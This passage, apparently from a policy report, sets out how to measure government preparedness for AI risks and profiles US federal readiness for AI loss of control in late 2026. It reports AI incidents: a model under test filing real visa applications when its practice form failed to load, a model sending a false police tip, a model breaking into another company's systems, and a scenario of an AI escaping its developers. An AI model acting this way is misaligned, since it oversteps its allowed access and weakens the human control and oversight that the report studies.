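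Some of the narrowing may not be real, because the early yes-or-no answers don't convert neatly to a five-level scale and different countries took part in each period. In 2022–2023 the two methods showed no significant difference on 25 of the 28 questions, but a comparison of only 22 pairs could have missed moderate differences.

Different standards of proof may partly explain the remaining gap. Bishowkarma and colleagues suggest that officials may give credit for a capacity because it exists, while outside experts want to see that it works. Scores from the two methods differed most for countries in the middle of the scale, where it is hardest to decide whether a partly working system deserves a 3 or a 4.

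Closer agreement makes the scores more reliable, but both methods could still be wrong about how a country would perform. In the study by Haider and colleagues, external evaluation scores had a correlation of +0.37 with deaths, so they predicted deaths no better than the index did. In the 2024 Ledesma study, after the adjustments for reporting, age and income, a 10% higher external score went with 15% fewer deaths, while a 10% higher index score went with 10% fewer. This suggests that visiting a country may improve the assessment, but many countries have never had an external evaluation.

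### What carries over to AI

No AI emergency has yet caused harm that researchers could measure and compare across many countries, so nobody can calculate correlations like these for AI preparedness scores. When such an event happens, researchers could easily repeat some of the mistakes of the early pandemic studies.

Counts of AI incidents will have the same problem as counts of COVID-19 deaths. If two countries each have 100 incidents, and one government detects 60 while the other detects 5, the better-prepared country will appear to have twelve times as many. AI has no general equivalent of excess mortality, but for some harms researchers could use power cuts, hospital closures or insurance claims, which people notice even if they don't know that an AI system was responsible.

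Countries also differ in exposure. Flights from China were a better predictor of when a country would find its first case than its preparedness was, and the number of data centres or AI agents in use might likewise predict AI incidents better than preparedness does. A fair test of a score could follow five steps.

1. Publish the scores before the event, and do not revise them for the test.
2. Choose a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the government's own reports.
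3. Adjust for how exposed each country was.
4. Check whether the score forecasts results better than national income alone.
5. Repeat the analysis later, when countries that escaped the first incidents have had time to face others.

The lessons about self-assessment should apply more directly to AI, because they concern how officials answer questions and have little to do with disease. If an AI index relies on governments rating themselves, its developers should define each level by evidence outsiders can check, send outside assessors to a sample of countries, and publish how the assessors' scores differ from the governments' own.

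The particular predictors are less likely to apply to advanced technology risks. Trust mattered in the pandemic at least partly because governments needed millions of people to stay at home or accept a vaccine. An order to disconnect an AI system may need the cooperation of only a few companies, so public trust could matter less, and how quickly one minister decides could matter much more.

Even comparing countries' preparedness scores with their losses may not work for some AI risks. In the pandemic, each government's decisions strongly affected how many of its own people died. If an AI system escaped from a data centre, the damage could occur anywhere, but the outcome might depend mainly on how well prepared the host country was. A well-prepared country might then suffer as much as an unprepared one because the host country had failed to act. The correlation between countries' scores and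 their own losses could be close to zero even though the host country's preparedness had decided the outcome.

AI-enabled cyberattacks would be easier to study. The same attack can hit many countries within days, and each country has to restore its own hospitals, banks and power supply. Researchers could compare each country's recovery time with a preparedness score published before the attack.

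## Choosing indicators for each question, with the United States as an example

The Global Health Security Index was more useful as a list of gaps than as a forecast of deaths. Likewise, most indicators are good for answering one question and poor for others. The table lists six questions about a government and the indicators that suit each.

| Question | Best indicator | Cheap substitute | How often to update | Main error |
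|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have decision-makers heard of the risk? | Anonymous survey of the officials who would decide | Coded speeches and statements | Every six months | Treating silence as ignorance |
| Do they understand it? | Factual test, plus an unscripted explanation of how the harm would happen | Follow-up questions at hearings | Yearly, and after each change of minister | Crediting an official with an assistant's words |
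| Can the state learn more? | Share of major models its staff tested before release, and days allowed for each | Number of filled technical posts | Every three months | Counting access that a company can withdraw |
| Does someone have authority? | Lawyer's opinion on whether a named official could order a specific act | Past orders under the same law | Yearly, and after each new law or ruling | Assuming that a power over one company reaches every computer |
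| Are there people and money? | Filled posts and spending, compared with what the assigned tasks need | The annual budget | With each budget, and every three months for posts | Counting posts that nobody has filled |
| Does the response work? | Times from unannounced exercises and real incidents | Share of exercise recommendations completed on time | After every exercise or incident | Relying on a test that was too easy |

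Collecting most of the best indicators requires the government's cooperation, but an outsider can collect most of the substitutes from public records. An evaluator who uses a substitute should report less confidence in the answer, but shouldn't change the answer itself. If officials rarely give speeches about a risk, for example, the evaluator should report with low confidence that they are ignorant of it, rather than report that they are moderately ignorant.

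Update intervals depend on how quickly things change. If a change is equally likely at any time between two updates, the record will be wrong for half the interval on average, which is six months for yearly updates and about six weeks for quarterly ones. The US centre that tests AI models lost one director in April 2026, and *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that the next left in July. An evaluator who checked every March would have missed both departures.

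### Rules for choosing and recording evidence

1. Name the risk precisely, and search for every term that officials use for it. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) is an executive order of 29 September. It told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* A search of federal documents for the old term would show attention falling from October, even if officials discussed the subject as much as before.
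2. Score awareness and preparedness separately, and enter each piece of evidence only once. A testing centre's staff, for example, belong only under preparedness.
3. Prefer costly actions to words. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes the leaders of a new White House task force, who told AI companies that delayed notification of incidents "will not be tolerated". Their first official meeting discussed no new laws or rules, so the warning had cost the government very little. A statute or a larger budget would be better evidence.
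4. State the date of the evidence. The Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, report that most of the act lapsed on 30 September 2025 and that Congress had not renewed it by 1 November. Anyone scoring federal powers a year later would need a newer source.
5. Record "unknown" apart from "no". The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 told the Defense Department to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, including AGI, by April 2026. The act is evidence of a mandate. Whether the committee has met, and whether anybody has used its work, should stay "unknown" until there is evidence either way.

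### What counts as loss of control

In this example, loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operator's wishes and neither the operator nor the government can stop it promptly. The US government has started to use a broader definition. On 16 October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the testing centre, published voluntary practices for AI incidents, written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

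As Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, a "control incident" is one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator put in place. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Unlike an ordinary cyber incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates from the AI system. The definition excludes actions caused mainly by an attacker, such as a criminal who plants hidden instructions for an agent to read.

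Hoefer's main example is a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. This looks like a control incident under the federal definition, but nothing suggests that Anthropic could not have stopped the model once its staff noticed.

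A count of control incidents therefore measures possible early signs of the risk in this example, and the count itself is uncertain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 incidents between July and October, and puts the likely total at over 80. The writer is an executive at Mitiga, a security company with a commercial interest in the subject.

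### What the federal government can find out

The November 2025 report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), by Egan and colleagues, makes nine main recommendations. Two concern situational awareness, four policy agility and three incident response. For situational awareness, it recommends that the government strengthen the testing centre and get more information from AI developers.

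The centre has a lot of work for its budget, and much of that work has little to do with loss of control, so its total budget overstates what the government spends on testing for that risk. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told the centre to test frontier models for national security risks, assess Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, and develop standards for secure data centres. In March 2026 the centre also agreed to help federal agencies evaluate the AI tools they use (Smith, 2026, *GSA, CAISI Partner to Advance Federal AI Evaluation*).

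Egan and colleagues estimate that the centre needs $59.2 million a year. Its $10 million allocation is 17% of that, close to the 12% implied by the Institute for Progress's estimate. Both think tanks favour more funding, but $10 million would be enough only if their estimates were several times too high.

The number of staff is less clear. Transformer reports that the British institute has more than three times as many, but it doesn't give a headcount. Pay is a likely obstacle to hiring. The best-paid role under NIST's AI evaluation budget for fiscal 2025 paid $164,000, while a job on OpenAI's evaluation team in November 2025 paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares.

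The centre's access to models depends on the companies' goodwill. OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements in 2024 that let the centre test models before release. Egan and colleagues argue that such arrangements could weaken because a developer that reports problems in its own model can make it look riskier than a competitor's. They add that lawyers reportedly advised one company not to help the government assess weapons risks because of possible liability.

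In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the part of its website that described testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Removing a web page doesn't end an agreement, so the evaluator should record the current terms as unknown. Transformer points out that neither the government nor the AI companies are legally required to act on the centre's findings.

The visa applications are a small test of whether the government can discover such incidents without a company's help. The model submitted them through the government's own website, but Anthropic reported them. The State Department may have had no reason to look closely at a few incomplete forms. Still, the case provides no evidence that federal monitoring would detect an AI agent behaving like an ordinary member of the public.

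### How quickly federal policy can change

For policy agility, Egan and colleagues recommend a working group on AI and national security, contingency plans for particular scenarios, regular reports to Congress, and a common approach with allies. The nearest equivalent to the working group is the Super Intelligence Force, the task force that President Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it.

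The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until 12 February 2027. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, relaying a report by POLITICO, says the charter requires the force to find ways to improve the ability of the government and companies to respond to threats. The White House chief of staff can extend the force's term or transfer its work to an agency.

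Egan and colleagues envisioned a more lasting body, modeled partly on the Cyber Response Group, which has brought senior officials together since 2016 and meets even when there is no crisis. A four-month task force can write plans, but we don't yet know whether it will still exist if a system escapes in March.

The force has asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, and one of the report's three subjects is "model control and accountability". The request is useful evidence of awareness, because the White House has named something close to loss of control as a subject for official study. It would become evidence of preparedness if the report led to new powers, staff or plans.

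Federal law has changed less. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. That suggests there was no general federal requirement to do so in October, although the force had already said that companies "must" disclose incidents immediately.

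Congress has considered several bills that would help.

- A Senate bill from February 2026 would write the testing centre into law, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.
- A House bill would do the same, and the House science committee approved it in June (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to raise the centre's funding to $100 million a year, then withdrew it because the right amount was uncertain, FedScoop reports.
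- A bill to protect whistleblowers at AI companies was still in committee in November 2025.

A bill in committee shows that some legislators understand a problem, but it gives officials no new powers. An evaluator should record the date of each bill's last confirmed step and count the bill towards preparedness only once it becomes law.

The administration has relied more on promises from the companies. On 29 September, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a White House accord on internal checks and outside reviews. El Cronista describes it as voluntary and apparently without legal force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that the companies have since promised to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and want an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

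Those dates make the accord easy to check, even if nobody can enforce it. They also leave the government little time to learn from it. If the committee first meets on 31 January, the task force will have 12 days left.

### Who would respond

The Action Plan also calls for adding AI to the government's existing incident procedures. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's aim of limiting harm to critical services when AI systems fail. The table gives the status of three items on 5 December 2026.

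| Action Plan item | Confirmed progress | Status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST includes AI in standards and response frameworks | Workshop in May, ten voluntary practices in October | Partly done |
| CISA revises its incident-response playbooks to cover AI | None confirmed | Unknown |
| The government sets up a centre for sharing information on AI threats | None confirmed | Unknown |

The ten practices cover preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down an agent that misbehaves, and confirming it is contained before it resumes work. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, NIST describes them as progress on the Action Plan's recommendation.

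MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST will update its main guidance on incidents, perhaps with one part on cyberattacks and another on misuse and malfunctions. The road map mentions tabletop exercises only as a possibility and sets no deadlines.

These documents are good evidence that technical officials understand the problem. Executive Gov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises what more than 400 people discussed at the May workshop. Participants noted that disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent that can use several connected services. Investigators may also be unable to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can respond differently to similar inputs.

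The ten practices are weaker evidence that the government is prepared, because they are mainly for organisations that train or test AI agents. A developer could follow all ten even if the government had no plan for a system the developer couldn't stop.

Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is designing a system for companies to report incidents to the government. Faster reporting will shorten only the delay after someone notices an incident. When an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, the company took 72 days to detect it and about another week to tell the police, so a rule requiring immediate notice would have saved only about a week.

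### What has changed since 2024

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier assessment of the same government. It presents three detailed scenarios and examines how federal officials would detect the threat in each, escalate it to senior people and respond. In the loss-of-control scenario, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research. Progress becomes too fast for the staff to follow, and the system eventually escapes their control.

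The account of escalation is the most useful part. An official who hears that a model has become very good at AI research may not know whom to tell. Even if the warning reaches a senior official, they may dismiss it because research ability sounds much less dangerous than knowledge of weapons.

Wasil and colleagues based their ten recommendations on their own analysis of the scenarios. They did not test how officials would behave, so the 2024 baseline is a set of informed judgements.

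| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regular interviews with developers' staff | No confirmed programme | Unknown |
| A hotline with AI security experts | Michael is designing a reporting system, and three agencies accept reports | Partly closed |
| Government auditors inside companies | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors | Open |
| An AI emergency preparedness office | A temporary task force | Partly closed |
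| More expertise and awareness of threats | New guidance, and a risk report on the way | Partly closed |
| Plans with triggers for action | Voluntary practices for developers, but no confirmed government plan | Unknown |
| Emergency drills | None confirmed for loss of control | Unknown |
| Protection of model weights, the files that make up a trained model | No confirmed federal requirement | Unknown |
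| Clear responsibilities for each agency | Named leads for coordination and reporting, but none confirmed for commanding a response | Partly closed |
| International coordination | A testing partnership with Britain, and US–Chinese agreement that safety measures are necessary | Partly closed |

None of the ten gaps has clearly closed. Five have partly closed, one remains open, and the status of the other four is unknown.

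Escalation has probably improved most. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues worried that senior officials would not recognise a warning. Two years later, a White House task force responded publicly within days to just 20 unprocessed visa applications. But a model had already broken into another company's systems that summer, and officials might have paid less attention to the applications if they had come before the break-in.

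The legal basis for detection has weakened. In 2024, President Biden's executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their plans and share the results of safety tests. Wasil and colleagues thought the order left gaps, since a company that noticed a dangerous ability outside a formal test might not have to report it. Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and its replacement is voluntary.

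### Two profiles

The profiles below use three levels of confidence. High means that a public document or action settles the point, or that sources with different interests agree on it. Medium means that the point rests on one good source, or on several that leave room for doubt. Low means that the point is inferred from evidence about something else.

**Awareness of loss of control in the US federal government, 5 December 2026**

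| Question | Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have senior officials heard of the risk? | Yes | High | Task force's request for a risk report, October |
| Has Congress heard of it? | Some members clearly have | High | Hearings and bills, to July |
| Do technical officials understand it? | Yes, fairly well | Medium | NIST workshop and practices, May to October |
| Do the president and his senior appointees understand it? | Unknown | – | Public statements only |
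| Has that understanding changed decisions? | A little | Medium | Practices and reporting system, October |

The fourth row is the hardest to fill in. The president has dismissed fears about AI and, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", but neither statement shows how well he understands the risk. Clayton told senators that when something is both an opportunity and a threat, "you better get your arms around it". This shows concern, but it could apply to almost any technology, so it doesn't show that he knows how control might fail.

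Obernolte was more specific at a hearing in July, where he referred to "the loss of control at OpenAI" when arguing that the testing centre's work was urgent. But he is one informed legislator, and both the scoring of Congress and the Institute for Security and Technology's survey predate the news of that summer's incidents.

**Preparedness for loss of control in the US federal government, 5 December 2026**

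| Question | Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the government learn more? | Partly, if companies cooperate | High | Voluntary testing agreements |
| Can it stop a model that its developer controls? | Probably | Medium | Order against two Anthropic models, June |
| Can it stop a model running on other people's computers? | Probably not in time | Medium | Brown University analysis, 2026 |
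| Is someone responsible? | Yes for coordination, unknown for emergency command | Medium | Task force charter, October |
| Does the government have its own response plan? | Unknown | – | None confirmed |
| Are there enough staff and money? | No | High | Allocation of $10 million, November |
| Has it practised? | Unknown | – | No confirmed exercise on loss of control |

The government is moderately aware of the risk and poorly prepared for it, both with medium confidence. The unknowns matter more in the preparedness profile, because a classified response plan, rehearsed in private, could raise the score considerably. But such a plan wouldn't by itself give officials a legal power they lacked or fill the testing centre's empty posts.

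The profiles should be easy to prove wrong. A law requiring companies to report incidents would improve the answer on learning more, and the answer on responsibility would get worse if the task force ended without a successor. An evaluator could update both tables soon after 12 February, when the task force's 120 days run out.

### If the risk were an AI-enabled cyberattack

The same government looks considerably better prepared for the risk that people use AI to attack computer networks. Much of what it needs already exists, because officials have dealt with hackers for decades.

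| | Loss of control | AI-enabled cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' understanding | Good among technical staff, unknown at the top | Good, with warnings based on real attacks |
| Coordinating body | Temporary task force | Cyber Response Group, since 2016 |
| Legal powers | Borrowed from other laws | Long-standing laws against hacking |
| Evidence of performance | Almost none | Real incidents and simulated attacks |
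| Awareness | Moderate (medium confidence) | High (high confidence) |
| Preparedness | Low (medium confidence) | Moderate (medium confidence) |

Public guidance and warnings provide specific evidence that the US government is aware of these risks. Executive Gov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026) reports that the agency explained how attackers use AI to automate each stage of an intrusion and which weaknesses they exploit. In August, the NSA and other agencies also warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, to probe Siemens industrial controllers. According to *AI #197*, an issue of Zvi's weekly AI newsletter, eight large technology companies joined the government in early December in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption.

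Simulated attacks also provide direct, though mixed, evidence of performance. *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026) describes attacks of this kind by CISA staff on two critical infrastructure operators. At the first, the attackers took over several workstations and moved to other systems without the security team noticing. The second operator's team caught and isolated the initial intrusion.

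Test results from two organisations that asked to be tested can't be generalised to the whole country, and CISA's staff may work more slowly than an AI system. But these results are still better evidence than anything available for loss of control, where an evaluator has to judge plans and powers that nobody is known to have tried.

Preparedness for cyberattacks rates below "high" because private companies own many of the targets and their defences vary. CISA's lack of early access to Anthropic's Mythos also lowers the rating.

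Some incidents belong in both the cyber and loss-of-control profiles. For example, OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face's computers. An evaluator can use the cyber profile to ask how quickly Hugging Face recovered, and the loss-of-control profile to ask how quickly OpenAI stopped the model.

### The case for existing agencies and powers

The low score for loss of control is based on the assumption that the government needs arrangements made specifically for AI. Some officials disagree. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, argues that product-liability and corporate-responsibility laws already give the government ways to hold developers accountable, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also wants the government to verify companies' safety claims, perhaps by having outside auditors report to the companies' boards.

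One argument for this view is that existing agencies already have investigators and lawyers, and courts recognise their powers, while a new agency might take years to hire anyone. General laws can also cover dangers that nobody foresaw, and the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. The June order against two Anthropic models relied on a general law.

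Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes a Justice Department task force that will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI. The task force's founding memorandum concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies that break the law. This focus suits AI-enabled cyberattacks much better than loss of control, where there may be no human attacker to prosecute.

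Legal experts also doubt that product-liability and anti-hacking laws fit AI models, because legislators didn't write them with AI in mind, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. Even a successful lawsuit would come months or years after the damage. It might make the next developer more careful, but it couldn't disconnect a system that was still running.

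Relying on lawsuits can also make detection harder. Hoefer points out that an honest incident report, which says what failed and when engineers knew, helps a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps people trying to prevent the next incident. Companies that fear prosecution may write less. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. Emergent sells AI software, so an evaluator should look for the official text before relying on this.

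Some members of Congress object that the arrangements may not last. Representative Lori Trahan said the task force lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress. The next president could abolish the task force in a day, whereas repealing a statute would take a vote in both chambers.

The argument that existing powers are enough is convincing for most AI-enabled cyberattacks, and for a runaway model whose developer is willing and able to switch it off. It is much weaker when the model is running on computers whose owner refuses to help or can't be found. An evaluator could settle part of the dispute by giving government lawyers that case and asking which official could order the computers disconnected, under which law, and how many hours it would take.
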